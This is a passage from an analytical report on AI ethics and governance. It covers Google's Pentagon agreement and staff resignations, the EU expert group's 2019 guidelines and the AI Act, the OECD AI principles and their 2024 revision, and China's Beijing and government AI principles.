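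In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson defended the agreement, saying the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security. The spokesperson gave logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure as examples of its work. Google also said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Nolan adds that Google could cite competitors that had accepted similar terms, and the legal and commercial risks of refusing.

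These are reasonable arguments for working with the military, and the 2018 text would have allowed most of the examples. But none of them explains why the Pentagon needed permission for every lawful purpose. Turner argued that Google could have offered the uses it considered ethical and withheld the others. He conceded that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, in which case he wanted Google to walk away.

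### Resignations and a union campaign

This protest was smaller than the one in 2018, and it did not change Google's decision. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists people once used to organise. The anonymous researcher said some employees did not know about the letter because management had never announced the agreement internally.

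In May, DeepMind workers in Britain tried to form a union, seeking an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds (Fortune, 2026). René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, announced his resignation in June. He accused management of losing its moral compass (Collins, 2026). When Turner published his own account in July, he knew of no one else but Mayrhofer who had left over the agreement.

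Two more senior departures followed in August, but neither is good evidence of protest. Dean left Google. Turner welcomed this as consistent with a pledge against autonomous weapons that Dean had signed in 2018, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive during a wider leadership change, according to Fortune.

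In October, Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind and told the BBC why. Kirsch thought that Google's governance was too weak for military and classified work, and that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI. Liguori also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she had joined in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids.

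The number of resignations may understate the opposition. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her for life from criticising Google, and that colleagues feared retaliation. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

### What deleting the pledge changed

Google does not appear to have changed its principles during this period. ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks companies' policies, captured the principles page on 24 September and 21 October 2026 and had recorded no change since it began monitoring. The clauses on benefits and risks, human oversight and unfair bias match the text of February 2025. Google's policy page, *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, still describes the company as "guided by our AI Principles". Pichai had called the original principles "concrete standards". *Our 2026 Responsible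 AI Progress Report*, by two Google executives (Richardson and King, 2026), calls the present ones "north star standards", which sounds more like a direction than a limit.

Hassabis told staff after the agreement that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to Turner. He was right that Google has weighed benefits against risks since 2018. But he had helped to announce the removal of three exclusions that applied regardless of the benefits, so his statement was wrong as a description of the text. Turner thinks that a promise to decide each case on its merits is not a principle, because a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. He also asks how Google can weigh the harms of military uses it will never hear about, a difficult question for a company that relies on a cost-benefit test.

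The old list may not have prevented the agreement. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people, and Google won its share of the 2022 cloud contract while the weapons pledge was in place. The drone contest also shows that Google could turn down weapons work without a published rule against it.

The rewrite had more effect on what employees could argue. In 2024 DeepMind staff could accuse the company of breaking its own rules. By 2026 Google no longer had a published rule against weapons, so the signatories had to ask for a new commitment, which management was free to refuse. They could still cite the promise of "appropriate human oversight", though Google decides what counts as appropriate.

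Some employees tried to design commitments that would be harder to remove. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a seven-member review body. Management could overrule the body but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees. To dissolve the body, Google would have to give advance notice and disclose any unresolved breaches. Hassabis asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an assessment, and Google signed the agreement a few weeks later. According to Turner, Hassabis had come to think that a board would probably make the wrong decision under real pressure, after he failed to win DeepMind a more independent structure within Google.

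Anthropic's limits were in a signed contract with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon could not remove them on its own. It had to demand that Anthropic give them up, and Anthropic was able to refuse, though doing so harmed it considerably. Google's 2018 exclusions were a public promise that Google could withdraw without anyone else's consent.

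## The EU guidelines of 2019 and their passage into law

The 52 members of the EU's expert group came from 28 countries, and 44% were women, according to Smuha. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz who was a member of the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. The companies included Google, IBM, Airbus and Nokia. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also count the industry's lobbying associations, which brings the industry total to 26, half the group. They count only four experts in ethics.

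Several members thought this was the wrong mix. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC found the group too dominated by industry and noted that it had no academic expert on data protection. The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member, complained in *Laying down the law on AI* of "a majority of business representatives", a slight overstatement. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had worked for Nokia and sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. Francesca Rossi of IBM and Jaan Tallinn, who had both helped make the Asilomar conference happen, were also members.

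The group had to adopt its documents by consensus, and would vote only if it could not reach one. Smuha argues that this prevented any one interest from imposing its views on the others. But a consensus rule also makes it easy to block proposals, and it is harder for 52 people to agree on a ban than on a general statement of concern. Members who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but none did.

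### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, six months after its first meeting. The draft has five principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. The group took them from AI4People, a project led by one of its members, the philosopher Luciano Floridi. AI4People had condensed six earlier sets of principles, including the Asilomar list, into four principles familiar from medical ethics and then added "explicability". The EU text is therefore partly derived from the Asilomar list, which explains some of the agreement between them.

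The public had until 1 February 2019 to respond. Some of the more than 500 comments cancelled each other out, since people found the draft both too negative about AI and too optimistic. Others led to changes:

- Many commenters thought the draft blurred law and ethics, and some suspected "ethics washing", meaning the use of ethical commitments to hold off regulation. The group set up a small legal task force to separate the two.
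- Commenters asked what to do when principles conflict. The group added a section on trade-offs.
- Some objected that only people can be trustworthy. AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, titled its response *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*. The experts kept the term but explained that it covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the technology.

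The group also dropped the principle "do good", which Smuha lists among the group's most controversial topics, and cut the requirements from ten to seven, mostly by merging them. For example, it combined safety with robustness and privacy with data governance. The only new requirement, societal and environmental well-being, kept much of what the draft had said about doing good.

### From a value to a question for a developer

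The final text begins with three conditions for trustworthy AI, which must be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness matters because a system built with good intentions can still cause harm if it works badly. The experts gave guidance on ethics and robustness but largely took lawfulness for granted, which Access Now considered a serious omission.

Below these conditions are four principles, which the group derived from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The seven requirements come next:

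1. Human agency and oversight
2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance
4. Transparency
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental well-being
7. Accountability

The assessment list is the last level.

A chatbot shows how the levels connect. In the draft, the experts reasoned that the right to dignity includes making choices about one's own life. People need to know what a system is to make an informed choice about it, which is one reason for the principle of explicability. The corresponding requirement is transparency, under which people must know when they are interacting with an AI system. The group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) then asks whether the organisation tells users of a chatbot that they are not talking to a human.

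A developer can answer that question with yes or no, and fix the product if the answer is no, which nobody could do with "dignity". But a developer can also answer yes because of a notice that no user reads. In their draft, the experts observed that people on the internet consent "without consideration", and they warned against treating the list as a set of boxes to tick. Access Now replied that open-ended reflection is appropriate only after an organisation has ticked all the boxes for legal and human rights compliance.

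The group had wanted to test the questions before releasing them, but nine months was too short. It published the list and proposed a pilot, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations gave feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum. The revised version appeared in July 2020 as ALTAI, a self-assessment tool available as a document and a prototype website. Organisations that use it do not have to show anyone their answers.

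### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting the group's red lines. They organised workshops and, according to Klöver and Fanta, proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification through facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger's own list also included AI that people can no longer understand or control.

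Metzinger described what happened next in a newspaper article of April 2019, quoted at length in a 2022 thread on the Nexa mailing list, an Italian forum on technology and society. Ala-Pietilä asked him "in a gentle voice" whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Then many industry representatives, and members who wanted a "positive vision", insisted on deleting "red lines" as well. Metzinger wrote that three of the lines disappeared and that the group watered down the rest into "critical concerns". Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, had got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them.

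Some of this must have happened before the public saw anything, because the relevant section of the December draft already has the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". At the start of that section, the group admitted that its members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were. The draft is also inconsistent about scoring citizens. In its chapter on rights, the group wrote that governments should "never" subject citizens to systematic scoring. A few pages later it objected mainly to scoring without consent or in breach of fundamental rights, and recommended an opt-out.

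In extracts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the final text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. He regarded "trustworthy AI" as a story for developing future markets, with the ethics debate as decoration.

Other members disputed his account. One of them, who signed only as "s.", wrote on the Nexa list that the red lines he remembered from Metzinger concerned superintelligence and conscious machines. Almost everyone in the group, he wrote, gave these ideas about as much credit as the conspiracy theory about chemtrails. They replaced two pages on the subject with a footnote, and he personally consulted colleagues one Saturday morning to change "science fiction" to "unrealistic". He added that the members were unpaid, organised their own work and faced no interference.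 Giuseppe Attardi, another participant in the thread, recalled that a member named O'Sullivan had made a simpler point on social media: Metzinger had signed the document without objecting. (This was probably Barry O'Sullivan, who chaired the group's work on policy recommendations.)

The December draft supports Metzinger on what the red lines covered. It has separate entries for identification without consent, covert AI, citizen scoring, autonomous weapons and longer-term risks. "s." seems to have remembered only the last of these, but his account is more useful on who wanted the changes. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, both academics, threatened to leave if the long-term concerns stayed in. Smuha also writes that members often did not divide by type of organisation on the most controversial points. Industry pressure may well explain why the words "red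 lines" disappeared, but it does not explain why the pages on superintelligence were dropped.

O'Sullivan is right about the signature, but this barely weakens Metzinger's argument. Someone can sign a compromise because it is better than nothing and still object to how the others reached it.

Bonefeld-Dahl, who had helped to lead the work on the assessment list, called the result a "breakthrough" in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) because such a diverse group had produced it. She also welcomed the pilot as a way to avoid unforeseen consequences. Access Now supported the framework too, but asked the Commission to set Europe's red lines itself. It expected the step from voluntary guidelines to regulation to be fairly easy because the principles rested on rights that EU law already protected.

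### From guidelines to regulation

In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the group called for exploring binding rules on the critical concerns. This is the best evidence against the charge that its work was meant to prevent regulation, although Klöver and Fanta report that the group had broken off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the ethics guidelines in time. Meanwhile, Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become president of the Commission, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days.

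In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper for consultation. Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh were disappointed again, and in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, in Tagesspiegel Background, they accused the Commission of failing to listen to its own experts. The Commission proposed a law, the AI Act, in 2021, and the EU published the final version on 12 July 2024.

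The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The experts had anticipated this in their draft, noting that recommending songs is less sensitive than recommending medical treatment. "High-risk" systems must meet the most detailed conditions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, they include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses creditworthiness, and safety components in power grids or surgical robots.

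The seven requirements appear by name in recital 27 of the Act. A recital is one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and it explains the law's purpose without creating duties. The lawmakers called the seven "non-binding ethical principles" there, although the experts had written them as something more specific than principles. The binding versions are in the articles on high-risk systems:

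| Requirement of 2019 | Closest duties for high-risk systems | What is missing or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | Oversight of systems that are not high-risk |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality standards for training and test data | Privacy, which the Act mostly leaves to existing data protection law |
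| Transparency | Automatic logs, technical documentation and instructions for use | Most explanations to the people affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data; accessibility for people with disabilities | Diverse development teams and consultation of those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty | Almost everything |
| Accountability | Quality management, assessment before sale and reporting of serious incidents | Independent audits in many cases |

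The Act did least to make societal and environmental well-being binding. It encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct on environmental impact, inclusive design and other parts of the 2019 guidelines. The main exception is that developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document how much energy the models use. Environmental harm is spread over many systems and is hard to attribute to any one of them, so it fits awkwardly into a law based on how dangerous each product is.

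The table also makes the transfer look more complete than it was. The experts wrote their requirements for all AI systems, but these duties apply only to high-risk ones. For most other systems, the seven requirements are still voluntary. Unusually, the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It has applied since August 2026, so the chatbot question from the assessment list now has a legal counterpart.

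### What became of the red lines

The Act bans nine practices, and some of them, such as social scoring, closely resemble what Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to exclude. The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments, which goes further than the 2019 discussion of scoring by public authorities. But it applies only where a score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of someone's life.

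Lawmakers split the guidelines' line on facial recognition into separate rules for different uses. Companies and public bodies may not build recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage. The police may not use live biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Identifying people afterwards from recorded footage remains legal but is classed as high-risk.

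The Act requires disclosure of covert AI rather than banning it as a category, though it does prohibit harmful manipulation and deception. It excludes military uses, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

The AI Act does not ban AI that people cannot control, but it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Recital 110 mentions problems of control, models that copy themselves and models that train other models. Most of the group had dismissed such concerns as unrealistic five years earlier. The chapter on general-purpose models was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which came before ChatGPT. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament added it during the negotiations.

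Other bans were not on the 2019 lists as reported. They include bans on emotion recognition at work and in schools, and on predicting from profiling alone that an individual will commit a crime. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### The timetable in December 2026

The last of these bans came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules on high-risk systems. (The European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). Its research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which is probably an error.) The current dates come from the research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

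| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure by chatbots; enforcement of the rules in force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a "sandbox", a supervised scheme for testing AI |
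| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The bans have applied since February 2025, but the main duties derived from the seven requirements do not yet apply to companies. One might have expected the reverse order in 2019, when the experts kept the requirements and dropped the red lines.

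Companies that break a ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). The maximum for most other breaches is €15 million or 3%. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission supervises general-purpose models and has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding duty, so a standard, much like the assessment list, turns a general condition into something an engineer can check. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. The expert group faced some of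 the same difficulty. Agreeing that data should be of good quality or that a person should be able to oversee a system is much easier than writing a test for it that works for both a recruitment tool and a power station.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. For those who want strict rules, the problem is the delay. An employer that uses AI to sort job applications in December 2026 must obey existing laws on data protection and discrimination, but the AI Act's rules on human oversight will not apply for another year.

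## The OECD principles and their revision in 2024

The OECD's Recommendation is not binding. Each government decides whether to carry out the principles through a law, a national strategy or advice to companies, whereas the EU followed its experts' guidelines with a law. Such recommendations are routine at the OECD, where governments have developed around 460 legal instruments of various kinds since 1961.

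### Drafting and structure

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group on AI. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then drafted the Recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other parts of the OECD and approved the text at a special meeting in March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May. A committee of governments had settled the wording, whereas the EU experts published their guidelines in their own name. This probably helps to explain why the OECD text is so cautious.

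The first half of the Recommendation contains five principles for "AI actors", the OECD's term for people and organisations with an active role in an AI system's life, from design to retirement. In the 2019 version, the principles covered inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The second half contains five recommendations to governments: invest in research, support the data and computing that AI needs, adapt policies and regulations, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally.

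Governments can carry out much of the second half of the principles themselves, for example by paying for research, but the first half depends largely on companies, which cannot formally adhere to the principles.

### The G20 and later adherents

The six non-members that signed in 2019 were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). China supported the principles a month later as a member of the G20, at the Osaka summit, but this did not make it an adherent, so the OECD's expectation that adherents will do their best to follow the principles does not apply to it. The OECD describes the G20's support inconsistently. In the background to the Recommendation, it writes that G20 leaders "welcomed" the principles drawn from its own, while elsewhere it writes that they "endorsed"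 them.

The number of adherents has grown slowly. White & Case's *AI Watch* gives a total of 46 for July 2021, and the OECD's (2024) report to its Council gives the same total for December 2023: the 38 OECD members, which by then included Colombia and Costa Rica, plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU became the 47th adherent in May 2024. National delegations in Brussels had no reservations about joining, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is unsurprising because the EU was about to adopt a much stricter law.

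Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counts it among ten non-member adherents, which fits a total of 48 if the EU is one of the ten. The OECD's main page on the principles, *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, gives no current figure. The Global Partnership on AI, which combined its work with the OECD's in 2024, has a different membership. Its 46 countries include India, Serbia and Senegal, none of which appears to have adhered to the principles.

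### A definition that lawmakers copied

The Recommendation has affected law most clearly through its definition of an AI system. Since November 2023, the definition has covered machine-based systems that work out from their input how to produce outputs that can affect their physical or digital surroundings. These outputs may be predictions, recommendations, decisions or content such as text and images, and a system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. Under the definition, systems can differ in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after release.

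The most practical change to the definition in 2023 was the addition of "content". An image generator arguably makes no prediction, recommendation or decision, so its developer might have claimed that the old definition did not cover it. The Council also recognised that input can come from machines as well as people, and that some systems keep changing after release.

The EU used the new definition in the AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, used it in its convention on AI. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* also lists Japan and the United States among the places where lawmakers or regulators have taken up its definitions. The OECD changed the definition six months before the rest of the Recommendation, saying only that it had seen a "window of opportunity". It probably moved early because the EU was still negotiating its Act and the Council of Europe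 did not finish its convention until March 2024.

A definition like this helps determine which products a law covers. If two jurisdictions use the same definition, a company may need to work out only once whether its software counts as AI, though it still has to find out what each jurisdiction requires.

### The revision of 3 May 2024

The table shows the main changes to the five principles.

| Subject | 2019 | Since May 2024 |
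|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Systems should be safe under foreseeable misuse | Also safeguards against uses outside the intended purpose and against intentional or unintentional misuse |
| False information | Not mentioned | Address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies |
| Stopping a system | No specific clause | People should be able to override, repair or retire a harmful system |
| Traceability and risk management | Under safety | Under accountability |
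| Bias | "Bias" among the risks to manage | "Harmful bias" |
| Intellectual property | Only in the preamble | Among the risks to manage |
| Environment | "Protecting natural environments" | The same, plus "environmental sustainability" |

Many of the changes respond to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content and had spread quickly since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The OECD reasoned that planning for normal use and foreseeable misuse was no longer enough, because people can use AI systems for tasks their developers never intended, including cyberattacks.

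The revised text has two clauses on false information. One makes addressing it part of respecting human rights and democratic values. The other calls for mechanisms to strengthen "information integrity" where technically feasible. Both require respect for freedom of expression, but the Council did not specify who should judge what is false, or what to do when addressing false information conflicts with free expression.

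The clause on overriding a system came partly from discussions about people losing control of AI, including at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. This origin fits poorly with the OECD's claim, in *Evolving with innovation*, that its principles address tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios".

The 2024 revision changed what people can expect on transparency, although the OECD described the changes as clarifications. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an AI system were supposed to be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. AI actors should now give that information, along with information about the data used, to everyone affected, but only "where feasible and useful". They should still give people who are harmed enough information to challenge the output.

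The environmental change was small, and the OECD called it a "minor addition". In its report to the Council, the OECD read the principle as supporting energy-efficient AI, although the principle does not mention energy. The labour market heading already contained the word "transformation" before the revision, although Menaf, in *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, describes a switch from "transition" to "transformation" and sees a deeper commitment in it.

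The Council also required the committee to report for future reviews within five years of the revision and at least every ten years after that. Ten years is a long interval for AI, given that the 2019 definition lasted less than five years.

### How the OECD measured implementation

The OECD based the revision on its 2024 report to the Council, which concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. The report relied mainly on the database of national AI policies. Twice a year the OECD invites officials in about 70 jurisdictions to report their policies through a structured survey. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from adherents and the EU. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were developing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017.

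The OECD counted about 400 initiatives on data, computing and other infrastructure, more than 300 on inclusive growth and well-being, about 290 on research and over 200 on skills. It gave no such totals for fairness, transparency, safety or accountability, and mostly described examples instead, such as a compulsory human rights assessment for algorithms used by Dutch public authorities.

These figures measure government activity. A strategy counts whether or not it changed how anyone builds AI, and a government might have written it without the OECD. One of the examples for transparency is a French law from 2016, three years older than the principles. The OECD still concluded that the evidence "indicates progress by Adherents" on each of the ten parts of the Recommendation. There was no target for each principle, so it is hard to see what would have counted as a lack of progress. The OECD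 was most critical about jobs, where it wanted governments to do more to monitor the effects of AI.

Governments can also reverse the policies that the OECD counted. The report cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI several times, but President Trump has since revoked it. No other adherent could make the United States keep it.

The evidence is better where governments used the OECD principles explicitly. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on them for their national strategies, and Denmark and Ireland for their public sector guidelines. Israel and the UK reflected them in their own principles for AI across the economy. This shows that officials found the principles useful, but not that AI became safer or fairer in those countries.

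The OECD also sent government delegates a questionnaire in December 2023. Most of the governments that answered thought adhering to the principles had helped them. Some had struggled to turn such general principles into practical measures, and some lacked technical knowledge or money. They suggested more detailed guidance, technical standards and better monitoring. Several thought the principles would not be enough to deal with the risks of AI without regulation or other measures.

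Few governments seem to have answered every question. The OECD received 17 responses about the opportunities of generative AI and only seven about its risks. It reported that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, but a majority of those seven could be as few as four of the 46 governments.

### Guidance and reporting since 2025

The OECD has since produced some of the detail that governments asked for. In February 2025 it launched a voluntary reporting scheme for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, had requested the scheme to support the code of conduct from its 2023 "Hiroshima process". Organisations published 25 reports that year, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. In May 2026 the OECD simplified the scheme and added tick-box answers to make the reports easier to compare.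 Between June and September, 31 organisations reported.

The new version includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Twenty of those 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. The organisations reported on their own practices, and participation is voluntary, so those with the weakest practices can stay out.

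In February 2026 the OECD published the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which explains how companies can apply the AI principles together with its older guidelines on responsible business conduct. AusNCP, the Australian contact point for those guidelines, calls it the "most comprehensive AI risk management guidance available" (*OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, AusNCP, 2026). OECD Watch, a civil society network that had pressed for a stronger text, was disappointed that the guidance left out many human and environmental risks, but still considered it useful.

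The OECD also introduced the OECD.AI Index (2026) that month to measure implementation. The index combines existing figures on AI policy with new ones and follows the five recommendations to governments rather than the five principles for AI actors. A country could presumably score well by investing in research and training, even if companies there did little to make their systems fair or accountable.

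### Vagueness and a common vocabulary

Critics can argue that so many governments agreed because the text required so little of them. The phrase "consistent with the state of the art" appears four times in the five principles, with small variations, and many of the duties depend on the context. For example, an employer that gives a rejected applicant a one-sentence explanation can argue that this was appropriate to the context.

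The principles are also compatible with very different policies. The EU has adopted a law with bans and fines. In 2023 the UK proposed non-binding principles, based on the OECD's, for existing regulators to apply. If both implement the Recommendation, it does not settle the hardest decisions about regulation.

The OECD regards this flexibility as an advantage. It argues that governments can adapt non-binding principles to local conditions, and that shared definitions allow national rules to be "different but not conflicting". It also says it avoided the word "ethics" because ethical beliefs vary between cultures, and chose more specific terms such as fairness and transparency. This argument is weak for fairness, since cultures disagree about that too.

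The argument for a common vocabulary is stronger. The EU and the Council of Europe both used the OECD's definition of an AI system in binding texts, which should make it easier to comply with both sets of rules. But the definition is one of the most precise passages in the Recommendation, so its success supports agreeing on exact terms much more than it supports principles that each government can interpret for itself.

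Even detailed texts overlap only partly. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared the OECD's reporting scheme with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the scheme's questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and 58% of those show strong or partial alignment. Companies can therefore reuse evidence they have already prepared for the EU. But only about 46% of all the questions (58% of 80%) are even partly aligned with the EU rules, even though the EU adheres to the OECD principles and uses the OECD's definition of AI.

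## The Beijing principles and China's official AI ethics documents

China supported the G20's AI principles but has not signed up to the OECD's. Chinese institutions have published several AI ethics documents. The Beijing principles, the best known of these abroad, came from a research academy. A government committee issued separate principles about three weeks later, and the two texts differ enough to affect any comparison with the EU or the OECD.

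Yi Zeng, who led the drafting of the Beijing principles, also started an online collection of AI principles from around the world, according to TechNode. He therefore probably knew the foreign texts well. The academy is close to both the state and industry. It has government backing, and its founding members include Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan and Xiaomi, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Xinhua reported that the industry alliance that endorsed the principles involves Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

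### Fifteen principles for research, use and governance

Seven of the 15 principles cover AI research and development, three cover its use and five its governance. Much of the first group would be familiar to a European reader, including the requirements that developers benefit humanity, control risks and respect "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". One principle, "Be Ethical", covers fairness, transparency, explainability, predictability, traceability, auditing and accountability. The EU experts discussed several of these at length under separate requirements.

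The principles on use are a little more unusual. Under them, users should know enough about a system to operate it as its designers intended. People whose rights a system affects should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data or leave the service if something unexpected happens. The academy also wanted education and training to help people adapt to AI emotionally and psychologically as well as technically.

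Commentators often single out harmony as the most Chinese element. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, considers its use in ethics unique to China. But under the heading "Harmony and Cooperation", the Beijing principles make a fairly practical proposal that disciplines, organisations and countries work together to avoid a "malicious AI race". The Asilomar participants had asked competing teams to cooperate for much the same reason. The accompanying philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" is more distinctive and reflects Zeng's interest in harmony between people and machines. He also led the drafting of a separate set of "Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles".

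The academy paid more attention than most to who gains economically from AI. It encouraged openness in AI platforms to prevent data and platform monopolies, and wanted different regions and industries to have equal opportunities to develop. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent run some of China's largest platforms, so their alliance's endorsement is surprising, though it did not oblige any of them to open anything because the principle only encourages openness.

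The academy advised caution in promoting AI applications that could have "huge impacts on human employment". This goes further than the OECD, which asked governments to prepare workers for change. The academy also wanted people to explore new forms of work that use human strengths. It did not say how many jobs would have to be at risk before caution applied, or whether caution meant delaying an application, testing it on a smaller scale or refusing it.

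Another principle is that the rules for AI should match its stage of development, so that they neither obstruct proper uses nor fail to protect society and nature. A government could use this principle to justify delaying strict rules on the grounds that a technology is too young, or to justify tightening the rules as systems improve. The academy expected its list to need more detail and called for guidelines on particular fields. It later published one such set, *Artificial Intelligence for Children*.

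The last Beijing principle calls for continuing research into the risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The EU experts had dropped most of their material on such systems a few weeks earlier. On this subject, the Beijing principles are closer to the Asilomar list than to the EU or OECD texts published that spring.

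### The government committee's eight principles

*China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) reports that the Chinese government created a committee on AI governance in February 2019. On 17 June the committee issued eight principles, which appear in full in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). They cover harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety, shared responsibility, international collaboration and "agile governance", which means finding and resolving risks while the technology develops. MERICS called them the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics until then.

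The two Chinese lists share some people as well as ideas. Zeng sat on the government committee with other academics and with executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. Both lists contain the phrase "community of common destiny", a Chinese foreign policy slogan, and both oppose monopolies over data and platforms. So it is fair to call the Beijing principles "government-backed", as *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* does. The article also applies the label to the government committee's principles and to an industry alliance's draft pledge on self-discipline.

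Although the Beijing principles were government-backed, the committee left several of the academy's more striking ideas out of its own governance principles. These refer to human rights and personal privacy but not to dignity, freedom or autonomy. They contain no warning about employment or an AI race, and they refer to "increasingly advanced AI" without naming superintelligence. The committee also added that AI development should rest on "safeguarding societal security" and that international cooperation should fully respect each country's own approach to governing AI.

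Anyone who quotes the Beijing principles as China's position credits the government with commitments that its own committee did not make. A reader might conclude, for example, that the government had officially advised caution about AI that replaces workers. It can also be unfair to Zeng and his colleagues, because it makes their work look like diplomacy.

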